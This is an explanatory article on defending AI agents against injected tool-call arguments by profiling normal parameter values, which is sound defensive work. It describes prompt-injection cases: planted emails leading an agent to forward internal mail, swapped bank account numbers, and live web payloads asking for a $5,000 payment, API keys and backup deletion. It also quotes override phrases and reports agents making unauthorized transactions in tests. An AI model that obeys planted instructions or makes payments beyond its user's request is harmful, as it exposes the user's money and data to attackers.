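# Detecting injected arguments in AI agents' tool calls by profiling normal parameters

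## Tool calls, injected arguments and the idea of a parameter profile

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as sending email, moving money, editing files or operating a web browser. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with a value for each of the function's inputs. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function. Agents also read material written by strangers, such as incoming email and web pages, and strangers can sometimes use it to influence what goes into a tool call. One way to detect this is to compare each new tool call with the agent's earlier ones.

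Take an invented accounts assistant at a small British firm. It has three tools: `read_inbox` fetches new mail, `send_email` sends a message, and `pay_invoice` transfers money to a supplier. A normal payment looks like this, in the data format JSON:

```json
{
  "tool": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "invoice_id": "INV-20418",
    "payee": "Harlow Print Ltd",
    "account_number": "40718825",
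    "amount": 1184.50,
    "currency": "GBP"
  }
}
```

Here `account_number` is a parameter, a named slot, and `"40718825"` is the argument, the value that fills the slot in this call. The same parameter takes different values over thousands of payments, so any regularity in those values is a property of the parameter.

The developer describes each tool to the model in a schema, which lists the tool's name, purpose and parameters, along with each parameter's type and whether the model must fill it. The schema for `pay_invoice` might require `account_number` to be a string of eight digits and `amount` to be a positive number. Software can reject a call that breaks these rules, but any eight-digit account number satisfies them, including a thief's.

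### How planted text reaches a tool call

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker changes what an agent does by planting text in content the agent reads. (In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instruction.) For example, an attacker might email the firm that uses the accounts assistant. When an employee asks the assistant to go through the inbox, it calls `read_inbox`, and the software adds the result, including the attacker's text, to the same text stream as the employee's request. Language models can't reliably tell the attacker's text from the employee's request. If the model treats the attacker's text as part of the job, its next tool call does what the attacker wanted, and the software runs that call with the employee's permissions.

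Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case of this kind, in which an email contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, without picking a victim, and reach any agent that summarises one of them.

Only some tools can bring in injected text. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that learns an agent's normal behaviour from past runs. It separates retrieval tools, which read data, from action tools, which have effects in the world, and then splits the retrieval tools by who controls the content. An email client's contact list counts as trusted, while incoming messages and attachments do not. In the accounts assistant, injected text comes in through `read_inbox` and does its damage through `send_email`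 and `pay_invoice`.

An injection can do damage in two ways. It can make the agent take an action nobody asked for, like forwarding the messages in Anthropic's example, or it can change a value inside an action the user intended. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the second kind parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. They write a tool call as a pair (*g*, *θ*), where *g* is the tool and *θ* its arguments. An added action puts a new pair into the run, while parameter poisoning keeps the intended *g* and alters one or more components of *θ*. Parameter poisoning succeeds when the attacker's value appears in a call that runs.

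The table shows both forms in the accounts assistant.

| Tool | Parameter | Normal call | Injected call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | `to` | billing@harlowprint.example | records@mail-store.example |
| | `subject` | Remittance for INV-20418 | Fwd: supplier correspondence |
| | `body` | 45 words | 9,200 words |
| | `attachments` | 1 file | 31 files |
| `pay_invoice` | `invoice_id` | INV-20418 | INV-20418 |
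| | `payee` | Harlow Print Ltd | Harlow Print Ltd |
| | `account_number` | 40718825 | 66120394 |
| | `amount` | 1184.50 | 1184.50 |
| | `currency` | GBP | GBP |

The injected email is an extra action, because the employee wanted a summary of the inbox, which doesn't require sending a message to an outside address. A defence that checks whether the user wanted any email sent has a fair chance of stopping it. The injected payment is harder to stop. The employee did ask the assistant to pay invoice INV-20418, and it pays the right amount under the right name, but eight digits of the bank details are different. The text that caused the change might be a polite note saying that the supplier has moved to another bank, with no instruction to an AI. Wang and colleagues got attacks of this general kind to succeed in up to 93% of test cases against an undefended agent.

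### Learning what is normal

A parameter profile is a model of one parameter's normal shape and values, learned from past calls. The field has no settled term for this. Shape means the properties of an argument that software can check without knowing the task: its type, length, format and range, whether it belongs to a known set, and whether it is present. After a few hundred payments, the profile of `account_number` might hold the forty accounts the firm has paid and each account's supplier, while the profile of `amount` might hold a usual range per supplier. Software scores every new argument against its parameter's profile and flags unusual calls, much as security researchers did with web request parameters in 2003. The method assumes that injected values differ measurably from normal ones.

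For some parameters, there is decent reason to expect an injected value to be new. A thief needs the money to reach an account they control, which the firm has most likely never paid before. Stolen mail likewise has to reach a mailbox the attacker can open. The reasoning is much weaker for `amount`, since a padded figure can fall within the range of past invoices. A new value is also poor proof of an attack, because firms take on new suppliers and old suppliers change banks. How useful a profile is therefore depends on how often legitimate calls carry new values, which varies a great deal between parameters.

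### Where the check sits

The check belongs in a gateway, software between the agent and its tools that intercepts each call before it runs and can hold or block it. Checking before the call runs matters because nobody can unsend an email, and a bank transfer may be just as hard to recover. Wang and colleagues put their defender in the same position because companies often cannot modify the third-party services their agents use. It can read the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history of the run and the pending call, and it can block or repair an argument without access to the model's internals or changes to the tools. A parameter profile alone needs even less information, only the pending call and a store of old ones.

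A gateway can stop only tool calls, so Sequeira and colleagues exclude from their defence any injection that affects only the agent's written answer, such as a false summary or a phishing link in a reply to the user.

In exchange, the check does not depend on recognising how the attacker phrased the injection, as filters on incoming text do. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, points out that phrases like "ignore previous instructions" appear both in attacks and in the many articles that security people write about attacks, so a filter built on the phrase flags both. Telling them apart takes context, such as whether the page hides the text from human readers, and Sewani says this analysis does not scale easily. Attackers are also moving away from the stock phrases. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective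 real attacks as increasingly similar to social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. A plausible story about a new bank account contains no odd string for a filter to find, but the new account number still has to appear in the `pay_invoice` call.

A company can run both kinds of check, as Anthropic does in its coding agent, Claude Code. One component inspects tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get through both. A parameter profile would check outgoing calls alongside the classifier, and would add a record of what the particular firm usually does, which a general classifier lacks.

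### Payloads on live websites

Until recently, most evidence about indirect injection came from laboratories. In April 2026, Sewani of the security company Forcepoint published ten injections from public websites. The company's X-Labs team had found them by searching for trigger phrases such as "If you are an LLM".

Two of the ten try to get agents to send money. One site had an HTML comment, which browsers do not display, with a PayPal payment link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and directions for completing the transfer. Another had altered its metadata, the machine-readable description of a page, to steer agents towards a donation through a payment link on Stripe, a card processor. Of the rest, one asked for secret API keys (the credentials that programs use to log in to services) and another tried to get a coding agent to delete a directory that appears to hold backups. Some are closer to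 pranks, such as a request for a poem about corn and an instruction to scatter the word "cows" through any summary of the page.

Sewani takes the exact amount and the step-by-step directions as signs that the $5,000 payload was meant for immediate use rather than as a probe. That is plausible, though a prankster could also have chosen a round number. Sewani's post documents planted text but describes no agent that actually paid.

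The accounts assistant could not have made that payment through the link, because its only payment tool takes an eight-digit account number. If the tool did accept payment links, a profile would flag the destination, because the firm has only ever paid bank accounts. It might not flag the amount, since plenty of firms pay invoices of that size. Besides financial assistants, the possible targets Sewani names include browser agents with saved payment details. A browser agent pays by clicking and typing, and the arguments of clicks are probably much less regular than those of `pay_invoice`.

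Other companies have found similar material. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists unauthorized transactions among the aims of the web injections in its telemetry, and counted 22 techniques for building the injections. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google researchers published real cases in the same week as Forcepoint, drawing on a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month. For email, which matters more to an accounts assistant, the evidence is a laboratory test. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney hid an instruction in the formatting of a message and fed it to a summariser with no defences, and the attack worked every time.

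All ten of Sewani's payloads are instructions, but a search for instruction phrases could hardly have found anything else. It would have missed a web page or email that merely gives a wrong account number. The live finds therefore show that people are planting text for agents to obey, including text about payments, but not how often anyone has tried parameter poisoning outside a laboratory.

### How often current models follow injections

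Developers train their models to ignore injected instructions, and as of late 2026 this training works well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum on them.

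Harder attacks still get through. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems, tested the model on 1,810 selected attacks covering coding, computer use and tool use, including some aimed at unauthorized payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For an inbox, this figure is more relevant than the success rate of a single attempt, because sending fifteen emails takes an attacker about as little effort as sending one. Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, its most robust model so far on a Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios. Both companies have since released successors, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

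These numbers don't measure the chance that a changed account number slips through. OpenAI defines the indirect attacks in its internal tests as malicious instructions that try to redirect an agent beyond the user's request. An agent that pays the right invoice to the wrong account is still following the user's request, based on the information it has. A model could resist nearly all planted instructions and still act on a false statement about a supplier's bank details, as a careful human clerk might.

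Agents also make wrong payments without injection. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources, and counted the unintended outcomes. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, and in 4.3% when it also had a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 38.0% and 7.4%. OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use. But a gateway that compares a payment with past payments applies the same check whether the wrong account number came from an attacker or an honest mix-up.

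## Recording calls and sorting their parameters

Before the accounts assistant can have profiles, the firm needs a record of its past calls. The gateway can keep one, since every call passes through it. For the payment to Harlow Print, a useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | accounts assistant, with model version | Separates agents that share a tool, and dates any change of model |
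| User | employee 14 | Allows comparison with the same person's earlier calls |
| Task | "pay this week's invoices" | Allows comparison with similar requests |
| Tool | `pay_invoice` | Identifies the parameters |
| Schema version | hash of the tool's definition | Shows which past calls are comparable |
| Arguments | `account_number` = 40718825, and so on | Supplies the values to learn from |
| Preceding calls | `read_inbox` | Shows whether the agent had just read outside content |
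| Outcome | ran; supplier confirmed receipt | Keeps bad calls out of the profile |

Many tools take nested lists and objects, so the gateway has to flatten the arguments into paths and values. For example, the names of three attached files become three values under the path `attachments[].name`, which gets a profile like any other parameter. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that extracts every string from a call, up to 32 levels of nesting and 10,000 strings. It treats any call it can't fully unpack as suspicious, because the unread part could contain anything.

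The outcome field matters because it helps keep successful attacks out of the history of normal calls. If an injected payment went through in March and nobody removed it from the history, the thief's account is a known account in April. Sequeira and colleagues count a run as benign only if no data the agent could read contained an injection, which they can know because they ran the attacks themselves. A firm has to rely on indirect signs, such as a supplier's confirmation or a few weeks without a dispute. The log Sequeira and colleagues use also records where each argument came from, but they don't fully trust this field because the agent fills it in.

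Standard logging may leave out the arguments. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, has a place for each tool call's identifier, name and arguments, but operators must opt in to recording them. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, gives privacy as a main reason for letting operators switch off such recording.

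### Hashing private values

A log of every recipient, account and message would be worth stealing, so the firm can store a hash of each private value instead. A hash is a code computed from the value that nobody can directly reverse. The same account number always produces the same hash, so the gateway can still check whether the firm has paid an account before, and under which supplier's name.

A plain hash protects account numbers badly, though. Only 100 million eight-digit numbers exist, so a thief with a copy of the log could hash all of them and look up the matches. The hash function therefore needs a second input, a secret key that the firm stores separately from the log. The firm could instead tokenise the values, replacing each with a random token and keeping the pairs in a guarded table, where someone with permission can still look up the original.

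Once values are hashed, the gateway can only check whether they match exactly. Two addresses that differ by one letter get unrelated hashes, so it can no longer search for lookalikes or check length, format and range. It can keep some of these checks by recording what they need before hashing, such as the length of a message or the domain of an address. Amounts are hardly worth hashing, because profiling them depends on knowing their size. Any clean-up of addresses and account numbers also has to happen before hashing, or two spellings of one address will count as two recipients.

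### Five kinds of parameter

What a profile can usefully hold depends on how the parameter's values behave.

| Kind | In the accounts assistant | What to profile |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices | `currency` | The options in use and how often each occurs |
| Slowly changing pools | `to`, `payee`, `account_number` | Known values, and which ones belong together |
| Numbers | `amount` | The usual range |
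| Patterned identifiers | `invoice_id` | Format, prefix and rough place in the sequence |
| Free text | `subject`, `body` | Length, and the presence of links or bank details |

A parameter's type in the schema is a poor guide to its kind. Both `account_number` and `invoice_id` are short strings of mostly digits, but accounts recur from month to month while every invoice number should be new. A payment is therefore worth checking if it goes to an account the firm has never paid, and suspicious if it reuses an invoice number the firm has already paid. Account numbers also don't count as numbers in the table's sense, because their average is meaningless.

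Counting each parameter's distinct values in the log is a decent way to start sorting them. If the firm makes 3,000 payments a year, a year's log might contain two values for `currency`, forty for `account_number` and nearly 3,000 for `invoice_id`. Someone who knows the business should still check the result, because in a short log, a parameter that gains new values over time can look like one with a fixed set of choices.

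The firm also has to decide which parameters could do harm, since those with regular values are not necessarily the dangerous ones. Sequeira and colleagues keep a list of sensitive arguments and, within it, a smaller set they call groundable, whose values come from a finite or slowly changing pool. The groundable set covers recipients, accounts, credentials, file references and product identifiers, and only these go into their allowlist. They leave out message bodies and web addresses, which change with every call. The allowlist therefore has no argument to check in a call that posts content to a web address.

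In the accounts assistant, `to` and `account_number` are both sensitive and groundable. The `amount` and `body` parameters are harder to handle because a wrong value in either can be expensive and the firm cannot list the right values.

### Which past calls to compare with

An argument is unusual only compared with some group of earlier calls. An invoice for £9,000 may be ordinary for the firm but unheard of from Harlow Print, which has never billed more than £1,500. Narrow groups reveal such differences but contain fewer calls. With 3,000 payments a year and forty suppliers, each supplier has 75 payments on average, which is probably enough to establish a usual range. If the firm also splits them among six employees, each group has about twelve. Many groups will have only two or three, and then almost any amount looks new.

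The best split differs between parameters. A supplier's bank account is the same whoever pays it, so splitting `account_number` by employee wastes data. Email recipients vary with the sender's job, so splitting them by employee makes sense. Splitting by agent helps when two agents share a tool. If a second assistant sends newsletters through `send_email`, its thousands of recipients shouldn't count as known contacts of the accounts assistant. For a similar reason, Sequeira and colleagues store a tool, an argument and a value together in each allowlist entry, so a value accepted in one tool is not automatically accepted in another.

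Task type can be the most useful way to split calls, since a request to summarise the inbox should normally lead to no outgoing email. But the task label has to come from the user's request, before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote, because planted text could otherwise influence which profile applies. For all of these splits, a workable compromise is to use the narrowest group that has enough calls, perhaps thirty.

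### What schema validation already catches

Some bad arguments need no profile, because the tool's schema already forbids them. Many agents now receive their schemas through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting models to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and a client on the agent's side fetches the list. According to the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool comes with an `inputSchema` in JSON Schema, a language for describing valid data. A strict one for `pay_invoice` could look like this:

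```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{5}$"},
    "payee": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 80},
    "account_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 20000},
    "currency": {"enum": ["GBP", "EUR"]}
  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "payee", "account_number", "amount", "currency"],
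  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

With this schema, a validator rejects a payment of £250,000, a payment in dollars, an invoice number with a digit missing and a call that names no supplier. The last line makes it reject any field the schema doesn't declare, which JSON Schema allows by default. Without the `^` and `$` signs, the pattern would accept any text that contains eight digits.

The thief's account number still passes the schema check, and so does a slightly inflated amount. The firm could list its forty suppliers' accounts in an `enum`, which would turn the schema into an allowlist. Someone would then have to edit the schema for every new supplier, and the whole list of accounts would be in the model's context on every run.

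It is unclear how many real schemas are this strict. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers, and every tool had an `inputSchema`. The parameter descriptions stated some operational constraint for 77% of the tools, but gave security restrictions for only 1.83% and were empty for 9.7%. These descriptions are text for the model to read, which a validator cannot enforce. Shi, Fu and colleagues did not count uses of `enum`, `pattern` or `maximum`.

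Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no fatal schema error in any of 2,766 tools, but a schema can be valid and still accept any string. This looseness may be partly historical. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, explains that tool schemas could not use the full JSON Schema vocabulary until July 2026, so developers often left complicated rules in descriptions or application code.

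The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, but the gateway should too. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet and estimated that 31 had ways around schema checks and 52 accepted malformed protocol messages. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies weak input validation as the main root cause of the flaws in its dataset, and recommends that the protocol require allowlists, maximum lengths and limits on permitted characters.

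Some gateways add fixed rules about content. AEGIS searches arguments for 22 patterns, including those typical of database attacks, shell commands and access to sensitive files, then applies the operator's own JSON Schema policies. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, it blocked all 48 attacks and flagged six of 500 harmless calls, a false alarm rate of 1.2%. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model may take seconds to write a call, so checking every call before it runs adds little to the total time.

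The detection result is much weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the attacks from documented techniques and the attack categories largely match the pattern categories. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, catching all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries containing alternative conditions, so an agent that mostly queries databases would probably cause more false alarms. Yuan and colleagues propose learned profiles of behaviour as a future way to catch attacks that the patterns miss.

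### Tools that request data they do not need

Validation takes the schema as given, but whoever runs an MCP server writes its schemas and can include a parameter the tool doesn't need. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an out-of-scope parameter. In its example, a tool that looks up national parks also has a parameter for the name of the language model. The agent fills it in, the call passes validation, and the server's owner learns which model the agent uses. For the accounts assistant, the equivalent might be a currency converter with a parameter for the supplier's bank details.

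This attack succeeded in 76.5% of tests on average across ten models, the highest rate of the benchmark's twelve attack types. It succeeded against GPT-5 98.75% of the time, although GPT-5 resisted nearly every attempt to impersonate the user in a tool's response. The difference makes some sense, because models are supposed to fill in the parameters a tool declares. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and a model's own name is fairly harmless to reveal, so current models handling bank details might well do better.

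A parameter profile offers no protection against an extra parameter that was there from the start, since every past call filled it. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing the argument can make the call fail, so they suggest cleaning such values before forwarding them. It is easier to have a person compare the parameter list with the tool's purpose before the firm connects the tool.

### Pinning the schema

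A tool can also gain such a parameter after it is approved. *ETDI* (2025) uses the term "rug pull" for a provider's malicious change to a tool after the user has consented to it, and notes that clients typically don't recheck the definition. To guard against this, the gateway pins the definition by storing a hash of it at approval. It recomputes the hash whenever the server sends its tool list, and holds calls to the tool if the two hashes differ.

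The pin should cover descriptions as well as parameters. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that a tool's description and the descriptions inside its schema both enter the model's context word for word, so a changed description can carry an injection. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the MCP registry stores no versions of tool definitions, so the firm also has to keep its own copy.

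Most schema changes are harmless, which makes pinning tedious. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and found 580 schema changes that left every old call valid. Of these, 412 also allowed new calls. One release of Desktop Commander, which lets agents run commands on a computer, added a `shell` parameter that selects the program interpreting the command. At least 76 of the changes added or widened an argument that similarly controls what a tool does or where data goes. Such changes were concentrated in a few servers, and the sample was not random, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The paper also surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that asked for fresh approval when a schema widened, though the evidence for two was inconclusive.

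Pinning whole definitions would have produced 2,004 requests for re-approval across those releases, 807 of them for changes to titles or descriptions alone. Requiring re-approval only when the new schema might permit something the old one did not would have produced 645, but this rule ignores descriptions. For an assistant with three tools, pinning whole definitions is probably manageable, and it is the safer choice.

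Pinning cannot detect a tool whose behavior changes while its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) reports seven tools whose responses drifted although no recorded server version changed. Some of this drift was harmless, such as a new reading of current conditions, but a payment tool could change undetected in the same way.

When the firm approves a new schema, the old profile may no longer fit. If the next version of `pay_invoice` takes amounts in pence instead of pounds, every ordinary payment will look a hundred times too large. The gateway can use the schema version in the log to convert the old amounts, or it can restart only that profile.

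## Modelling what is normal for one parameter

The main ideas for building a profile come from web security and are more than twenty years old. When someone submits a form on a website, the browser often puts the contents in the address it requests, as in `access.pl?user=johndoe&cred=admin`. Here `access.pl` is a program on the server, and `user` and `cred` are its parameters. A tool call has a similar form, with a tool in place of the program. In *Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks*, Kruegel and Vigna (2003) built a detector that learns what each parameter of each program normally contains and reports requests that differ from it.

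The detector trains six models on a program's first 1,000 requests. Four score the value of a single parameter, and the other two score the whole request. Each returns a number p between 0 and 1, where 1 means normal.

### The six models

The length model stores the mean μ and the variance σ² of the lengths in the training data. For a new value of length l, it returns

p = σ² / (l − μ)²

Suppose the addresses in the accounts assistant's `to` parameter have a mean length of 22 characters and a standard deviation σ of 2. A new address of 40 characters is 18 above the mean, so p = 4/324, or about 0.012. (Within one standard deviation of the mean the formula gives more than 1, and software should cap p at 1.)

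The formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be a given distance from its mean, whatever its distribution. The limit is loose. If lengths followed a bell curve, a value nine standard deviations from the mean would almost never occur, but the formula allows for it up to 1.2% of the time. Kruegel and Vigna wanted a loose limit so that only obvious outliers would look suspicious. In the detector's next version, described in *A multi-model approach to the detection of web-based attacks* (2005), Kruegel, Vigna and Robertson counted every value shorter than the mean as normal, because the attacks they had in mind needed longer values.

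The character model counts how often each character occurs in a value, sorts the frequencies from highest to lowest and then ignores which character is which. In `passwd`, one letter makes up 0.33 of the string and four others 0.17 each, and `aabcde` gives exactly the same list. The profile is the average of these lists over the training data. To test a new value, the model groups the 256 possible positions in the list into six bins: position 1, positions 2–4, 5–7, 8–12, 13–16, and the rest. It then compares the observed count O in each bin with the expected count E:

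χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

A standard statistical table for five degrees of freedom converts χ² into p. Attack code often contains long runs of one padding character, which makes the top frequency far higher than normal. Shifting every letter of the code along the alphabet doesn't help the attacker, because the sorted list of frequencies stays the same.

The structure model infers a grammar, a set of rules that generates the past values. Many grammars fit any list of invoice numbers. One that allows only the numbers in the list rejects next week's invoice, while one that allows any string rejects nothing. To find a compromise, the detector starts with a state machine that reproduces only the training values, then merges its states for as long as this product grows:

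p(data | machine) × p(machine)

The term p(data | machine) is the probability that the machine generates the training values, and it falls as the machine becomes more permissive. The term p(machine) is higher for smaller machines. It is proportional to 1 / Π (N + 1)^(t + e), where N is the number of states, t is the number of transitions out of a state, e is the number of characters the state can emit, and the product runs over all states. After training, the model returns 1 if the machine can produce the new value and 0 if it can't. It doesn't return the machine's probability for the value, because even ordinary values have tiny probabilities when millions of strings are possible.

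The membership model, which Kruegel and Vigna call the token finder, first decides whether a parameter draws on a small fixed set. A running count g starts at zero, rises by one with every new value and falls by one with every repeat. The model then calculates the correlation between g and the number of values x so far:

ρ = Cov(x, g) / √(Var(x) × Var(g))

For `currency`, nearly every value is a repeat, so g falls steadily and ρ is negative. The model therefore treats the values as a fixed set, stores them, and then returns 0 for any value outside the set. For `invoice_id`, every value is new and ρ is positive, so the model treats the values as random and returns 1 for all of them.

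The last two models evaluate the whole request. The presence model stores every combination of parameters in the training data and returns 0 for a new combination. The order model stores every pair of parameters that always came in the same order and returns 0 if a request reverses such a pair.

### The score and its threshold

The detector combines the models' results in a weighted sum:

score = Σ w(1 − p)

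Kruegel and colleagues set every weight w to 1. The detector scores each parameter and the request as a whole. It sets a threshold for each score by running the training data through the finished profiles and adding 10% to the highest score. It reports a request if any score exceeds its threshold, so an attacker can't hide one bad value among many normal ones.

In the email address example, suppose the longest address in the training data had 28 characters. Its p is 4/36, so it scores 0.889 if it is normal under the other models. If this is the highest score, the threshold is 0.978. The new 40-character address scores 0.988, slightly above the threshold, so the detector reports it.

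This rule has a weakness that neither paper discusses. With equal weights, each model can add at most 1 to the score. Once the highest training score passes 0.91, the threshold is above 1, and no model can set off an alarm by itself. One training address of 32 characters would be enough, because it scores 0.96 and raises the threshold to 1.056. An address of 400 characters would then pass if its length were the only odd thing about it. So would an address the firm has never written to, because a new value also adds exactly 1.

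The published figures suggest that this happened often. In the log from Google, the structure model returned 0 for 15,738 values and the membership model for 7,265, but the detector reported only 206 requests. This did little harm for web attacks, since most of them were abnormal in several ways, but an injected payment may differ from a normal one only in its account number. A gateway that copies the 2003 score should therefore give the membership model more weight, or let a new value in a sensitive parameter raise an alarm by itself.

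### Results on three websites

Kruegel and Vigna tested the detector on web server logs from Google, the Technical University (TU) of Vienna and the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). They removed known worm attacks from the logs, assumed the rest was harmless and counted every alert as a false alarm.

| Log | Period | Requests | Alerts | False alarm rate | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
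| Google | 1 hour | 490,704 | 206 | 0.042% | 4,944 |
| UCSB | 297 days | 4,617 | 3 | 0.065% | 0.01 |
| TU Vienna | 80 days | 713,500 | 151 | 0.021% | 1.89 |

Nearly half of Google's alerts came from search terms that contained unprintable characters or were extremely long, such as whole web addresses pasted into the search box. At the universities, some alerts came from harmless but plainly wrong requests, such as text in a field meant for an index number. The administrators thought people testing the site might have sent some of these.

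At these rates, an accounts assistant making 3,000 payments a year would cause at most two false alarms a year. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because web forms produce very regular requests, the profiles covered only the 13 programs with enough traffic to train on, and the high threshold kept alerts down.

To test detection, Kruegel and Vigna added eleven published exploits and the Code Red worm to the Vienna log, without changing any settings. The detector caught all twelve. With only twelve attacks, this result is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 22%.

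No model caught every attack. The three attacks most relevant to tool calls were short and exploited a web directory called Webwho. Both the character model and the structure model rated them normal. The membership model caught them because the parameter had taken only a few values in training.

### Why injected values look normal

In the attacks of 2003, an attacker who wanted to run code on a server had to fit that code into a parameter meant for a name or a number, which made the value longer and changed its mix of characters. An injected recipient, however, only has to be an address that the attacker controls. The table compares the supplier's and attacker's addresses from the earlier example of an injected email, using the same mean of 22 and standard deviation of 2.

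| Model | billing@harlowprint.example | records@mail-store.example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 27 characters, p = 0.16 | 26 characters, p = 0.25 |
| Characters per bin | 4, 7, 6, 5, 4, 1 | 4, 7, 6, 5, 4, 0 |
| Structure | name, @, domain | name, @, domain |
| Membership | known | new |

Only the membership check distinguishes the attacker's address from the supplier's. The length model scores the attacker's address as slightly more normal, and the character counts differ by one letter in the last bin. If the supplier's address were the whole profile, the chi-square test would give the attacker's address a p-value of 0.96.

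Bank account numbers show the same problem more starkly. A German IBAN, the international format for account numbers, always has 22 characters, made up of the letters DE and 20 digits. If the firm paid only German suppliers, the length profile would have a mean of 22 and no variance. It would reject any other length, but it would score an attacker's German IBAN as normal because that also has 22 characters.

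Kruegel and Vigna's broader assumptions carry over better. They assumed that normal use is regular, that attacks differ from it measurably, and that each program should have its own profile. These assumptions are reasonable for tools, as long as the measurements include which values are known and which belong together. Like their method, a gateway needs training data without attacks.

The order of parameters is probably useless for detecting injected tool calls. It worked on the web because browsers filled in forms mechanically while attackers wrote requests by hand. Here the same model writes both the normal and the injected calls, so the order should be much the same in both. Checking which parameters are present is more promising. If `send_email` had an optional field for blind copies that the assistant had never used, a call that used it would be worth checking.

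Length is still useful for detecting an attacker who wants to move a lot of data. In the earlier example, the normal email had 45 words and the injected one had 9,200. With a mean of 60 words and a standard deviation of 30, the Chebyshev formula gives the injected email a p of about 0.00001.

### The extension to databases

The same research group soon applied parameter profiles to calls between programs, which resemble tool calls more closely. *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003) profiled the requests that programs make to an operating system. *A Learning-Based Approach to the Detection of SQL Attacks* (Valeur, Mutz and Vigna, 2005) profiled the SQL queries that programs send to databases.

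Their detector removes the constants, such as names and numbers, from each query, leaving a skeleton. It keeps one profile for each combination of script and skeleton, much as a gateway would keep one for each tool. The type of each constant determines its models. Text gets models of length, characters, structure, beginnings and endings, and membership. Integers get only membership, so the detector can't flag a number for being unusually large.

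Valeur and colleagues also changed the score to the sum of −log p over the models, so it is no longer capped at 1. With natural logarithms, the address of 40 characters scores 4.4. A training address of 32 characters scores 3.2 and sets the threshold at 3.5, so the length model can again raise an alarm by itself. Because −log 0 is infinite, models that output only 0 or 1 need a small positive number in place of 0.

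In a test on PHP-Nuke, a program for running web portals with a long history of security holes, the detector caught all four attacks that Valeur and colleagues devised. It used about 0.4 milliseconds of processor time per query. On 15,704 harmless queries it raised 58 false alarms, a rate of 0.37%. The main cause was that all the training data came from one month, so the membership model stored that month as the only valid value. Valeur and colleagues then defined special types for months and years that accept any sensible value, and the false alarms fell to two.

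The same problem could easily arise with an accounts assistant's parameter for a due date or tax year, which is another reason for a person to check how the software has sorted the parameters.

### Format masks

Dates need a check that tests their format but allows new values. A format mask does this with a simple pattern, like the one for `invoice_id` in the schema. It serves the same purpose as the inferred grammar, but a person can read and correct it.

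Software can propose masks from past values, but choosing how general to make them is hard. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) lists seven ways to generalise the digit 9 in a date. It can stay a 9, or become one digit, one or more digits, any number, one letter or digit, one or more letters or digits, or anything. Because each part of the string offers similar choices, a short column of dates and times allows about 3.3 billion patterns.

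A good pattern has to match future valid values as well as past ones. For a column of dates from March 2019, the most precise pattern is "Mar, two digits, 2019", which matches every past value but fails on the first of April. A better pattern is "three letters, two digits, four digits". Song and He found that existing tools often made this kind of mistake when nobody reviewed their suggestions. On Microsoft's production data, Google's validation tool raised at least some false alarms on over 90% of text columns, and Amazon's did so on over 20%. The share of individual values falsely flagged would be lower.

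Their own system tests candidate masks on a large collection of similar columns. A small firm has no such collection, but it has few parameters, so a person who knows the business can check the proposed masks quickly. For `invoice_id`, that person might know that the numbers will soon need a sixth digit. *Automatic String Data Validation with Pattern Discovery* (2024) similarly uses human feedback to adjust patterns that are too general or too specific.

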